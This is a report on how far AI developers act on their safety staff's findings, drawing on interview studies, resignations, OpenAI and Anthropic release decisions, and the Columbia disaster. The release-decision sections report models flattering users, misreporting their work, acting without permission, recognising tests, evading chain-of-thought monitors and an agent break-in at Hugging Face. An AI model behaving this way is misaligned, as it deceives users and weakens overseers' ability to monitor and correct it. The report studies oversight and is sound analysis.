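A doctoral student whom the researchers call James interned at a company that judged itself by how much people used its platform. His job was to measure whether adding friction would make its AI products more responsible. To persuade anyone, his team had to show that the company would lose more money without the friction than with it, and he never saw evidence that strong. The company in effect counted only its own losses and put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to slow down.

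James also had three bosses in three months. Advisers without authority depend on knowing the right people, so a reorganisation can easily wipe out influence that took months to build.

One director told the researchers that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because the company was well managed and such issues rarely surfaced. Yet academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Only six replied, a very small sample, and just one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

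### Minimum viable ethics

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer conducted interviews between February and July 2023 with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies in the United States. Most were engineers, product managers or researchers. The interviews covered whether these people had established regular procedures and, separately, whether the procedures changed any products.

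Staff had often succeeded in getting procedures adopted. At some companies, ethics reviews were optional at first, and staff were "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part. The reviews became compulsory once senior leaders backed them. Other staff built fairness measurements into the system that engineers already used to test changes, so the results appeared next to business figures. A few participants thought senior leaders read the review documents closely, and recalled leaders questioning data that looked cherry-picked.

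They had less success with the products. Many participants could talk at length about finding and measuring problems but knew little about how product teams decided what to do about them. Fixing a problem may delay a launch or remove a feature, while measuring it rarely disrupts anyone's work. One applied scientist who joined a high-priority project three months before launch was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." This company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, so its written rules would probably have looked good to an outside assessor.

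Some testing teams also struggled to produce sound findings. One participant said product teams wouldn't give testers access to a version matching what customers would use, so the testers had to write their own scripts to collect outputs. Another said product teams sometimes kept release dates secret, which made it hard to finish tests in time.

Ethics staff did get products changed in three ways. The most effective was to cite the law. One participant said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override any amount of disagreement among executives. Staff could also present a problem as a defect in the product. Kate, whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. The third way was to use a crisis, such as public unrest or bad press, when managers briefly gave ethics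 staff more freedom to make changes. One engineer's fix for such a period led to a broader project on sensitive content.

Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the software industry's "minimum viable product", the simplest version worth releasing. Staff who have no authority over products can win approval for work they present as legal compliance or product quality, but most other concerns have to wait for a crisis. When one engineer wanted to promote better local content for civic engagement, the product team resisted because this "little sliver of content" wouldn't help it meet its main goals. The legal argument also led some teams to shift so much effort to compliance that they neglected other work, such as explaining to users how a system made its decisions.

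A frontier safety team that relied on these arguments would probably have a strong case against a model that leaks customers' files, because customers would complain and lawyers would worry. It would have a weaker case against a model that makes a rare attack on strangers slightly more likely, because no customer would notice and the law may not cover it. Frontier teams have some advantages over the people in these studies, including published thresholds and chief executives who talk openly about catastrophe.

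Ethics staff sometimes got part of what they asked for. Before one generative AI release, they wanted to block certain sensitive inputs and outputs, but the product team considered this ability an exciting feature and kept it. The team accepted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. Either the advisory role was working moderately well, or the product team was giving way wherever it had little to lose. It's hard to tell which without knowing how dangerous the feature was.

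Some of these staff didn't want more power. Many saw their job as supplying information, and one who was frustrated with product teams still thought the teams should make the final decision, since they also had to consider cost and the benefits to users. Both studies mostly report the advisers' side. The researchers didn't check the accounts against the actual decisions, so some of the advice product teams rejected may have been bad.

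### What product managers think they decide

Ethics staff generally thought that product managers had the power. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs in several countries about what helped or hindered responsible use of generative AI.

The managers mostly saw themselves as guardrails, upholding standards that senior leaders had set, rather than as gatekeepers who could stop a product. One said he trusted that colleagues had already approved an AI tool as responsible. If the ethics team thinks the product manager decides, and the product manager thinks somebody else has checked, a product can ship without anyone considering the warning. The managers may also have played down their power, because admitting it would mean accepting some of the blame.

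In the survey, 77% said that not knowing what responsibility looks like was a challenge, and 37% mentioned a lack of incentives. One interviewee explained that promotions depended heavily on shipping products. About 80% had taken at least one responsible step, most often protecting private data, which a manager can do alone without delaying anything. Only 14% had done adversarial testing, in which people attack their own system to find its weaknesses.

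People whose companies had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of doing adversarial testing compared with people whose companies had none. The ratio of probabilities is smaller. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, 14 times the odds would mean that about 42% of people with one did, which is between eight and nine times the share. Where leadership was committed, the odds of the various responsible steps were 1.9 to 4.4 times as high.

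These figures can't show that a policy causes testing. A company that already tests its systems by attacking them is likely to write a policy as well, and the same people reported both the policy and the testing. Only half of the respondents described themselves as product managers, and many worked in industries such as manufacturing and retail. The survey is better evidence about companies that use AI than about the few that build the most capable models.

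### Resignations and public warnings

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Both problems affect whether a safety team can produce sound findings at all. He soon joined Anthropic, a competitor.

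On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts on X. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the posts drew 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and was not on a safety team. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

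According to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

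Everyone in this exchange seems to have been well informed. Anthropic's chief executive and its head of alignment research publicly accept much of the warning, and the company continues to build more capable models because it thinks stopping while competitors continued would achieve little. More meetings between safety staff and management wouldn't settle that disagreement, but an agreement that also bound competitors might.

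Neither Coxon nor Hubinger described a specific finding that managers had ignored, so their statements are weak evidence about how safety advice affects individual releases. They are better evidence that some safety staff can be disappointed in a company even when it listens to them.

### The October dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the same incident. Wang was a programme manager.

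OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini there was a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, also quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three gave different accounts of why they were fired. Korbak said a manager told him, without putting it in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting work, and IT had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

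In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model, which the news site The Information had reported on 1 September. They also feared the company would use their dismissal to end METR's work or limit what outside auditors could see.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a rule about confidential documents, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. An independent investigator could compare this case with how OpenAI treated similar breaches by staff who didn't work on safety. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons not to publish details about former employees, but outsiders can't check its account without them.

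The dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three. Staff who don't know exactly what the three did can't be sure how to avoid doing the same. A tester who is unsure what she may tell an outside evaluator will probably say less.

People in the earlier interviews had similar worries. One man, whom Ali and colleagues call Dave, had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer. He left because he expected to find a serious problem just before a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. Several people in that study cited Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher whose departure from Google made headlines, as an example of the risk.

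### Fears about models nobody has released

In November 2026, more than two dozen people told the news site Axios about disputes over models that Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet released. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought researchers would solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

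OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. That delay is an example of safety work affecting a decision, although Anthropic didn't say who had asked for it or how long it lasted.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they don't show what share of employees agree, and some of the people Mills spoke to about these debates worked outside the two companies. The employees also mainly feared a choice that executives had not yet made. Some public statements count somewhat against their claim that executives are out of touch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development as the most important thing the company had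 published in a while. But a company gives up less by supporting a limit for everyone than by accepting one alone.

One option under discussion was to keep the most capable models inside the companies and never release them. Safety staff would then have no release date to work towards and would need to tie their advice to another event, such as the start of a training run. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged part of the problem, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

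### Who is free to speak

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements and others because their company's lawyers had advised against it. Four participants refused to be recorded. The people who did not take part may have had worse experiences than those who did, or fewer complaints.

Companies can influence even voluntary statements. When the researcher Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in 2025 to help design its model's character, he wrote about the decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), an essay that also discusses safety-minded people who work for AI companies. He wrote that he was speaking only for himself, but disclosed that he had shown the essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. This isn't sinister, but an employee who expects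 the company to read a draft may leave out the sharpest criticism without being asked.

Employees who own shares usually have a financial reason to stay silent, since they lose money if the public or regulators turn against the company. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested. That makes it less likely that he spoke for financial gain, though he could be sincere and still be wrong about the danger.

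Insiders also have reasons to exaggerate. Someone who has given up a career over a danger has a motive to keep believing in it, and an anonymous source can overstate a dispute without risking their reputation. Sceptics suspect that warnings about all-powerful AI serve as advertising for it. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports this suspicion and Coxon's denial that his fears were a "marketing stunt".

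Staff who think managers listen to them have less reason to speak publicly. A tester whose advice delayed a launch by a month doesn't need to resign or call a reporter, and the details are probably confidential. Much of the public case that AI developers listen to safety advice therefore comes from executives and spokespeople, who have an interest in making it.

Amodei made that case at length in October 2026, in reply to Nathan Calvin, an outside critic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Amodei listed decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money, including strict biological safeguards and its support for California's safety law. Calvin had pointed to decisions in the other direction, such as Anthropic dropping its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended that change as necessary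 for flexibility.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, accepted that the decisions on Amodei's list had been expensive, but he thought other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. If so, the company might have made some of them whatever its safety staff had advised.

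## Release decisions: when safety findings counted and when they did not

Individual release decisions are easier to judge than a general claim that a company listens to its safety staff, because they have dates, test results and an outcome. Most of the best-documented recent decisions were OpenAI's. The company wrote much of that documentation itself, so it is better evidence of what OpenAI did than of why it did it.

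### The GPT-4o update that felt slightly off

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days. A week after the launch, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described how the update had passed the company's review.

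Staff had run automated tests of the model's skills and personality, and experienced colleagues had talked to it in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. Finally, a small number of users had tried the new version so that OpenAI could see whether they preferred it.

The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. Some of the expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back because of these impressions alone. It released the update, and later described this as "the wrong call". Its account refers to the decision-makers only as "we".

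The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the tests and user trials over the experts. That's fair, but the experts had given managers little evidence. "It feels off" is no more useful than the poor intelligence report in Ashton's example. If a tester had reported that the model praised an obviously bad business plan in 30 of 100 conversations, managers would have found it much harder to go ahead with the release.

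The user trial was also a poor test for sycophancy, because people often like flattery. OpenAI had recently added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In effect, OpenAI trained the model partly to win users' approval and then treated their approval as evidence that the model was good.

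The testers' complaint reached the launch decision but was too vague. Some people at OpenAI probably could have made it more precise, since the company had research projects on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on a model. But that research was not yet part of the launch process, so the researchers who knew most about the subject were not involved in the decision. Monitoring specialists in the old central laboratories were in much the same position.

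OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see problems with the model's behavior, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI could correct the mistake quickly because it controlled the model, but it couldn't undo the effects of advice that people had already followed.

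Until then, OpenAI had used its tests for problems such as deception more to track progress than to block launches. It now promised that deception, made-up facts, unreliability and personality problems could block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to the launch process and planned early trials with volunteers. OpenAI said it would give testers' impressions more weight, but didn't say that testers could stop a launch.

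### Odd traffic in May, understood in July

In 2026, OpenAI took much longer to understand a vague signal. Staff saw odd traffic in May, but nobody understood what it meant until July, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The first of the four links failed here, because OpenAI noticed the traffic early but was late to work out what it meant. Executives can't act on a warning that nobody has formulated yet, but they are responsible for making sure someone investigates unexplained events.

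There is also no release date by which someone must explain strange traffic inside a company, so people with other work can easily leave it unexplained for weeks.

Once OpenAI understood the incident, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to isolate its systems better and expand its monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August, under new safety and security requirements. At the start of September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

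OpenAI also tested afterwards whether the safeguards it was then using for customers would have prevented the break-in, and it believes they would have. If so, the company already had adequate protection but had not applied it where its own agents were working.

### The Critical finding on GPT-6 Astra

In early August 2026, OpenAI tested Astra, which was still in development, for a few days. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded from the results and experts' assessments that it could not rule out Astra having reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The next day, OpenAI made this public in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and Axios, which OpenAI had given the story first, reported it in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

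OpenAI acted on doubt rather than a firm finding when it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. At the company where the doctoral student James interned, by contrast, the people who wanted to slow down had to prove their case.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI always meant to release Astra. Safety staff could therefore influence when it came out and with which safeguards, but there is no sign that anyone considered not releasing it.

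By 1 September, OpenAI had stronger evidence. Astra had scored 100% on an existing test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so they built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system, and it found ways into both. OpenAI concluded that Astra was at the Critical level.

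By then, OpenAI had also strengthened the safeguards. In a set of tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About a fifth as many attempts succeeded, before counting the separate filters around the model. OpenAI judged the protection sufficient and released Astra on 3 September, nearly four weeks after the first warning.

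OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to testers. It also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it internally, so some of the checking happens earlier.

All four links seem to have held for the cybersecurity finding. The finding was sound, and managers acted on it quickly enough to delay the release and change the safeguards. It's less clear who made the decision. OpenAI didn't mention in its announcements about Astra what its Safety Advisory Group had recommended or who had accepted the remaining risk.

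OpenAI's two-week training pause after the Hugging Face break-in also contributed to the delay. The pause covered some of Astra's training, so the company might have released the model late even if its test results had been reassuring.

### A finding that did not delay Astra

OpenAI's staff also found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to, but this did not delay the release. Many of these monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this text and less likely to put incriminating information in it.

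This matters because OpenAI had just strengthened its safeguards, including these same monitors. The company justified going ahead by saying that most of the worrying results came from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall to break security rules than its predecessor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour.

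These arguments are reasonable, though the last may be weaker than it looks. If the flags depended partly on reading the chain of thought, a model that revealed less there would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

The two findings may have had different effects because only one had a written threshold. OpenAI's rules specify what the company must do about a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. In its safety overview, OpenAI described the loss of monitorability as a trend it takes seriously, but didn't specify how far monitorability would have to fall before the company held a model back. A tester could therefore show that monitorability was getting worse, but not that Astra had crossed a threshold.

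Outsiders know about the monitoring result because OpenAI published it. OpenAI deserves some credit for this, and researchers can now check whether the trend continues in later models.

### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the next version. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Wall Street Journal, 28 September) that researchers had raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra during internal testing. OpenAI had planned to launch it within days or weeks. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

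Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had become worse in two ways. It did not always tell users accurately what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Jain as wanting development to be safe whether a model stays inside the company or goes to users.

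All four links held here too, and this time the decision was whether to release the model at all. The outcome also fits the promise OpenAI made after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. A bad result on deception helped stop a launch in September 2026, whereas in early 2025 OpenAI would mainly have recorded such a result to track its progress. This is some evidence that the new process made a difference, though OpenAI might have cancelled the model under the old one too.

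OpenAI hasn't disclosed when the researchers first reported the problem, how bad the scores were or who made the final choice. On 22 September, OpenAI said it had revised some of its alignment tests and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions. Those results would have given staff a baseline for judging GPT-6.1 Astra, though the timing may be a coincidence.

This release was easier to give up partly because its faults would have hurt OpenAI's own customers. A customer whose AI agent deletes the wrong files and then reports success will complain or cancel its subscription. Less of the harm would probably have fallen on strangers than in the invented release example, so OpenAI had more reason of its own to hold back.

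OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, which was only 25 days old. The company was due to hold its annual developer conference the next day, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). It still had a new product to offer. On 29 September, it updated the GPT-6 Astra system card with information about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A model that tends to act without permission would have been a bad choice for running those agents.

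OpenAI also did not abandon everything with the same version number. On 26 October, it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model called GPT-6.1 Terra.

Outside experts mostly welcomed the cancellation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people were debating it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information doesn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, who works on AI governance at Oxford, wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how companies reach such decisions.

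Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit but argued that a private company should not be the one to decide. His objection applies even when the company decides well, because if only OpenAI can stop a release, no one else can intervene when it chooses not to.

### What had changed by GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. If the cancelled model had come out in October as planned, it would have been the newest Astra for between two and a half and seven weeks. The cancellation therefore left OpenAI without a newer Astra for a fairly short time, though even a few weeks can matter when rivals are releasing models just as quickly.

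*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the main safety points from the new system card, which compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra and not with the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. This suggests that OpenAI had undone much of the decline it saw in GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders can't measure the improvement without that model's scores.

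GPT-6.2 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra in one respect, since it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it did not always report its actions accurately, which is a similar fault. The new model's problem may have been much smaller, or managers may have been willing to accept more of it the second time. OpenAI's "bar" clearly doesn't require every model to be at least as honest as the last one.

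The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argued that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in actual use. He may be too pessimistic, but a company that uses alignment tests to decide on releases needs them to predict behaviour outside the tests.

Barez had raised a related concern about GPT-6.1 Astra. Training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the problem. A good check would be new tests that the people training the model had never seen.

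The history of one finding about GPT-6.2 Astra is unusually clear because an outside organisation recorded the dates. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, received early access on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later. It had switched off the separate filters around the model to test whether the model itself would refuse to help people evade checks on synthetic DNA orders. The model refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them.

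According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the corrected model refused every request in the same test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. Every version had refused these requests when the normal filters were on.

Here the advice worked as it should. The testers delivered a precise result 18 days before the launch, and OpenAI fixed the problem in a week. But this was an easy case, because the company could make the fix with little or no delay to the release. It shows that a company will repair a weakness when the repair is quick, but leaves open what managers would have done if the repair had taken three months.

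### Anthropic's limited releases

Anthropic has used an option between releasing a model to everyone and not releasing it. For example, it split one model into Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) likens OpenAI's phased release to Anthropic's approach.

The split fits the testers' finding that the model could help people make known biological or chemical weapons. But the split depends on good vetting, since an approved organisation can still have a dishonest employee or a stolen password.

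A limited release also makes commercial sense. The company can still sell the safer version to the public, and the organisations that apply for the restricted version may need it badly enough to pay well. Safety staff who recommend a limited release are asking managers to give up much less than staff who recommend stopping the release altogether. Managers are therefore probably more likely to agree, so a limited release is weaker evidence of the safety staff's influence than a stopped one.

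Outside pressure may also have influenced the decision. Semafor noted that Mythos's capabilities had drawn scrutiny from regulators. A company that expects questions from officials has a reason to limit access even if its own safety staff have little influence. Anthropic's public account of what its testers found isn't enough to determine how much each of these reasons mattered.

The split also doesn't imply that Anthropic was generally more willing than OpenAI to slow down. In August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its work on models, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to continue (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Anthropic may have been right about its measures, but outsiders can't tell whether a company is continuing because its safeguards are good or despite a warning.

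### Which decisions become public

Companies usually have good reasons to announce that they have stopped a release. The announcement makes them look responsible, and it may also make them look impressive, since a model too dangerous to release must be very capable. OpenAI told Axios about its own slowdown, and its head of safety systems gave the Wall Street Journal an interview about GPT-6.1 Astra. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were expected to sell shares to the public soon, which gave them another reason to want to look careful.

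If OpenAI's managers had overruled the researchers and released GPT-6.1 Astra, Jain would be very unlikely to have given an interview about it. Overruled warnings mostly become public through leaks, official inquiries and court cases. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, for example, could reveal some of OpenAI's internal warnings. Sometimes a company discloses a warning itself after a visible failure, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update. If that update had been slightly less sycophantic, the testers' doubts would probably have stayed private.

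The public record can mislead, as an invented example shows. Companies A and B both announce every release they stop on their safety staff's advice. At each company, one overruled objection becomes public.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Objections by safety staff | 10 | 5 |
| Releases stopped and announced | 4 | 4 |
| Objections overruled | 6 | 1 |
| Overruled objections that become public | 1 | 1 |
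| Share of known objections that managers heeded | 80% | 80% |
| Share of all objections that managers heeded | 40% | 80% |

Managers at Company B follow their safety staff's advice twice as often as managers at the other company, although a newspaper reader would see four stopped releases and one overruled warning at each.

More generally, let *h* be the share of objections that managers heed, *a* the chance that a heeded objection becomes public, and *b* the chance that an overruled one does. The share of publicly known objections that managers heeded is then, on average, roughly:

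*ha* / (*ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*)

For Company A, *h* is 0.4, *a* is 1 and *b* is one sixth, which gives a public figure of 80%. The public figure is right only if *a* and *b* are equal. A company could therefore improve its public record by listening more to safety findings, or by adopting strict secrecy rules that make it harder for staff to talk, which would lower *b* without changing any decision.

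The bias can also work in the opposite direction, because much good advice never becomes a visible objection. A safety team might persuade engineers to change a model's training in its second month, and the finished model might then pass every test without anyone announcing the change. The public would not have known about SecureBio's finding either if SecureBio had not published it. A company that involves its safety staff early could therefore have no stopped releases, while one that calls them in three weeks before a launch might have several.

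### What a count of stops can prove

In September 2026, OpenAI gave up a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its own safety tests. The decision shows that safety findings can stop a release at OpenAI, at least when the model has serious faults and a replacement is only weeks away. Zeff called it a rare case for a major AI developer, so it is also useful evidence that such a decision is possible in this industry.

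A count of stopped releases can't show how often managers follow safety advice unless someone also knows how often they reject it. A rise in the count is also hard to interpret. Five stops in a year might mean that managers had become more careful, that the models had become more dangerous, or that the company was doing less safety work early in training and finding problems late.

Outsiders learn more from a company's decision to hold back a model if the decision was expensive. If a company delays a model for six months while a rival takes its customers, and the danger is mainly to people who will never use its products, commercial self-interest is a poor explanation. As far as outsiders can tell, none of OpenAI's recent decisions cost it that much. GPT-6 Astra came out within a month of the first warning, and GPT-6.1 Astra had a successor before the end of November.

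Kodak's case is easier to judge partly because Vinokurova and Kapoor could use internal documents to compare its forecasts with its decisions. But they published that work more than forty years after the first forecasts, and people deciding whether to trust an AI developer now cannot wait that long.

A company could give outsiders better evidence much sooner by publishing how many releases its safety staff advised against each year and how many of those went ahead. It could do this without revealing dangerous details. Managers might then press staff to call an objection a "concern" to keep it out of the count, so someone outside management would need to see the original advice.

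## Other industries: what happened when control units lacked power

Companies set up monitoring units to help the business find opportunities and threats, and control units, such as a bank's risk department or a spacecraft safety office, to restrain it. An AI developer's safety function may be more like a control unit, because its most important advice is often to wait. Control units have existed for decades, and investigators have published internal emails after some of their serious failures.

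### NASA's safety staff

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

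NASA's safety offices got most of their money from the programmes they reviewed. The shuttle programme "bought" safety services from each space centre, so its managers partly decided how much checking they would get, and the safety experts depended on those managers for their jobs. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one division chief represented the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters. The chief ran a pre-launch safety review for headquarters while advising the programme on safety, and so was reviewing their own work. Safety staff also couldn't carry out detailed analyses of their own, so in meetings they had to accept the engineers' analysis or argue with people who knew more than they did.

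NASA had heard these criticisms before. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority, and the programmes still funded safety staff elsewhere. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that NASA still had no "independent and effective safety organization". A review team reached a similar view in 1999. In 2002 a task force suggested giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed to approve a flight, so that it could stop any launch.

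### Three requests for pictures of the wing

NASA staff discovered the foam strike the day after launch, while reviewing film of it. The strike was larger than any they had seen, but no camera had a clear view of the damage, and one that might have helped was out of focus because its lens was badly maintained. They wanted the American military to photograph the wing in orbit. According to a teaching case by NASA (2011), the military's equipment was highly classified and far better than NASA's own. A formal procedure for requesting it had long existed, but NASA had rarely used it.

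The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for pictures. Bob Page, who chaired the film review group, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, in person on the second day of the flight. The engineers assessing the damage made the other two requests on the sixth day. Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired their team, emailed one of them to a manager in his own engineering department. Because he didn't send it up the mission's chain of command, shuttle managers thought the engineers wanted the pictures but the mission didn't need them.

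Hale phoned the Defense Department on the seventh day, and someone there began looking for suitable equipment. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, then had the effort stopped. According to The New York Times (2003), Ham later told reporters that she never learned of the requests. She had heard that somebody wanted pictures and spent much of 22 January asking who, without success. Her account could be true even though she stopped Hale's inquiry, since she may have thought that nobody needed the pictures. But the board found that managers spent at least as much time checking that people followed procedure as finding out why anyone wanted a picture.

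The engineers had to estimate the damage with Crater, a computer model based on debris about 400 times smaller than the foam. Crater predicted damage deeper than the shuttle's protective tiles, but the engineers discounted the result because they knew the model usually overestimated damage. On 24 January they spent 40 minutes presenting their analysis and its uncertainties. A manager then summarised it for Ham's team in about three minutes. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but reported no danger to the flight, and the official minutes left out the foam strike.

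Rocha's team had to prove that the shuttle was in danger to get the pictures, but they needed the pictures to prove it. Managers also had a reason not to look for problems, because NASA was trying to launch a part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004 and had no slack left in its schedule. Most of Ham's questions about the foam concerned its effect on the next mission.

Safety staff attended but said little in the meetings where engineers and managers discussed the damage. Mike Card, a safety manager at headquarters, however, raised the subject of pictures with a safety colleague in Houston and with Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official. O'Connor deferred to the shuttle managers. A week later, Card and the head of space flight discussed an offer of military help. The head of space flight accepted it only on the condition that it interfered with nothing else,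 but the military took no pictures.

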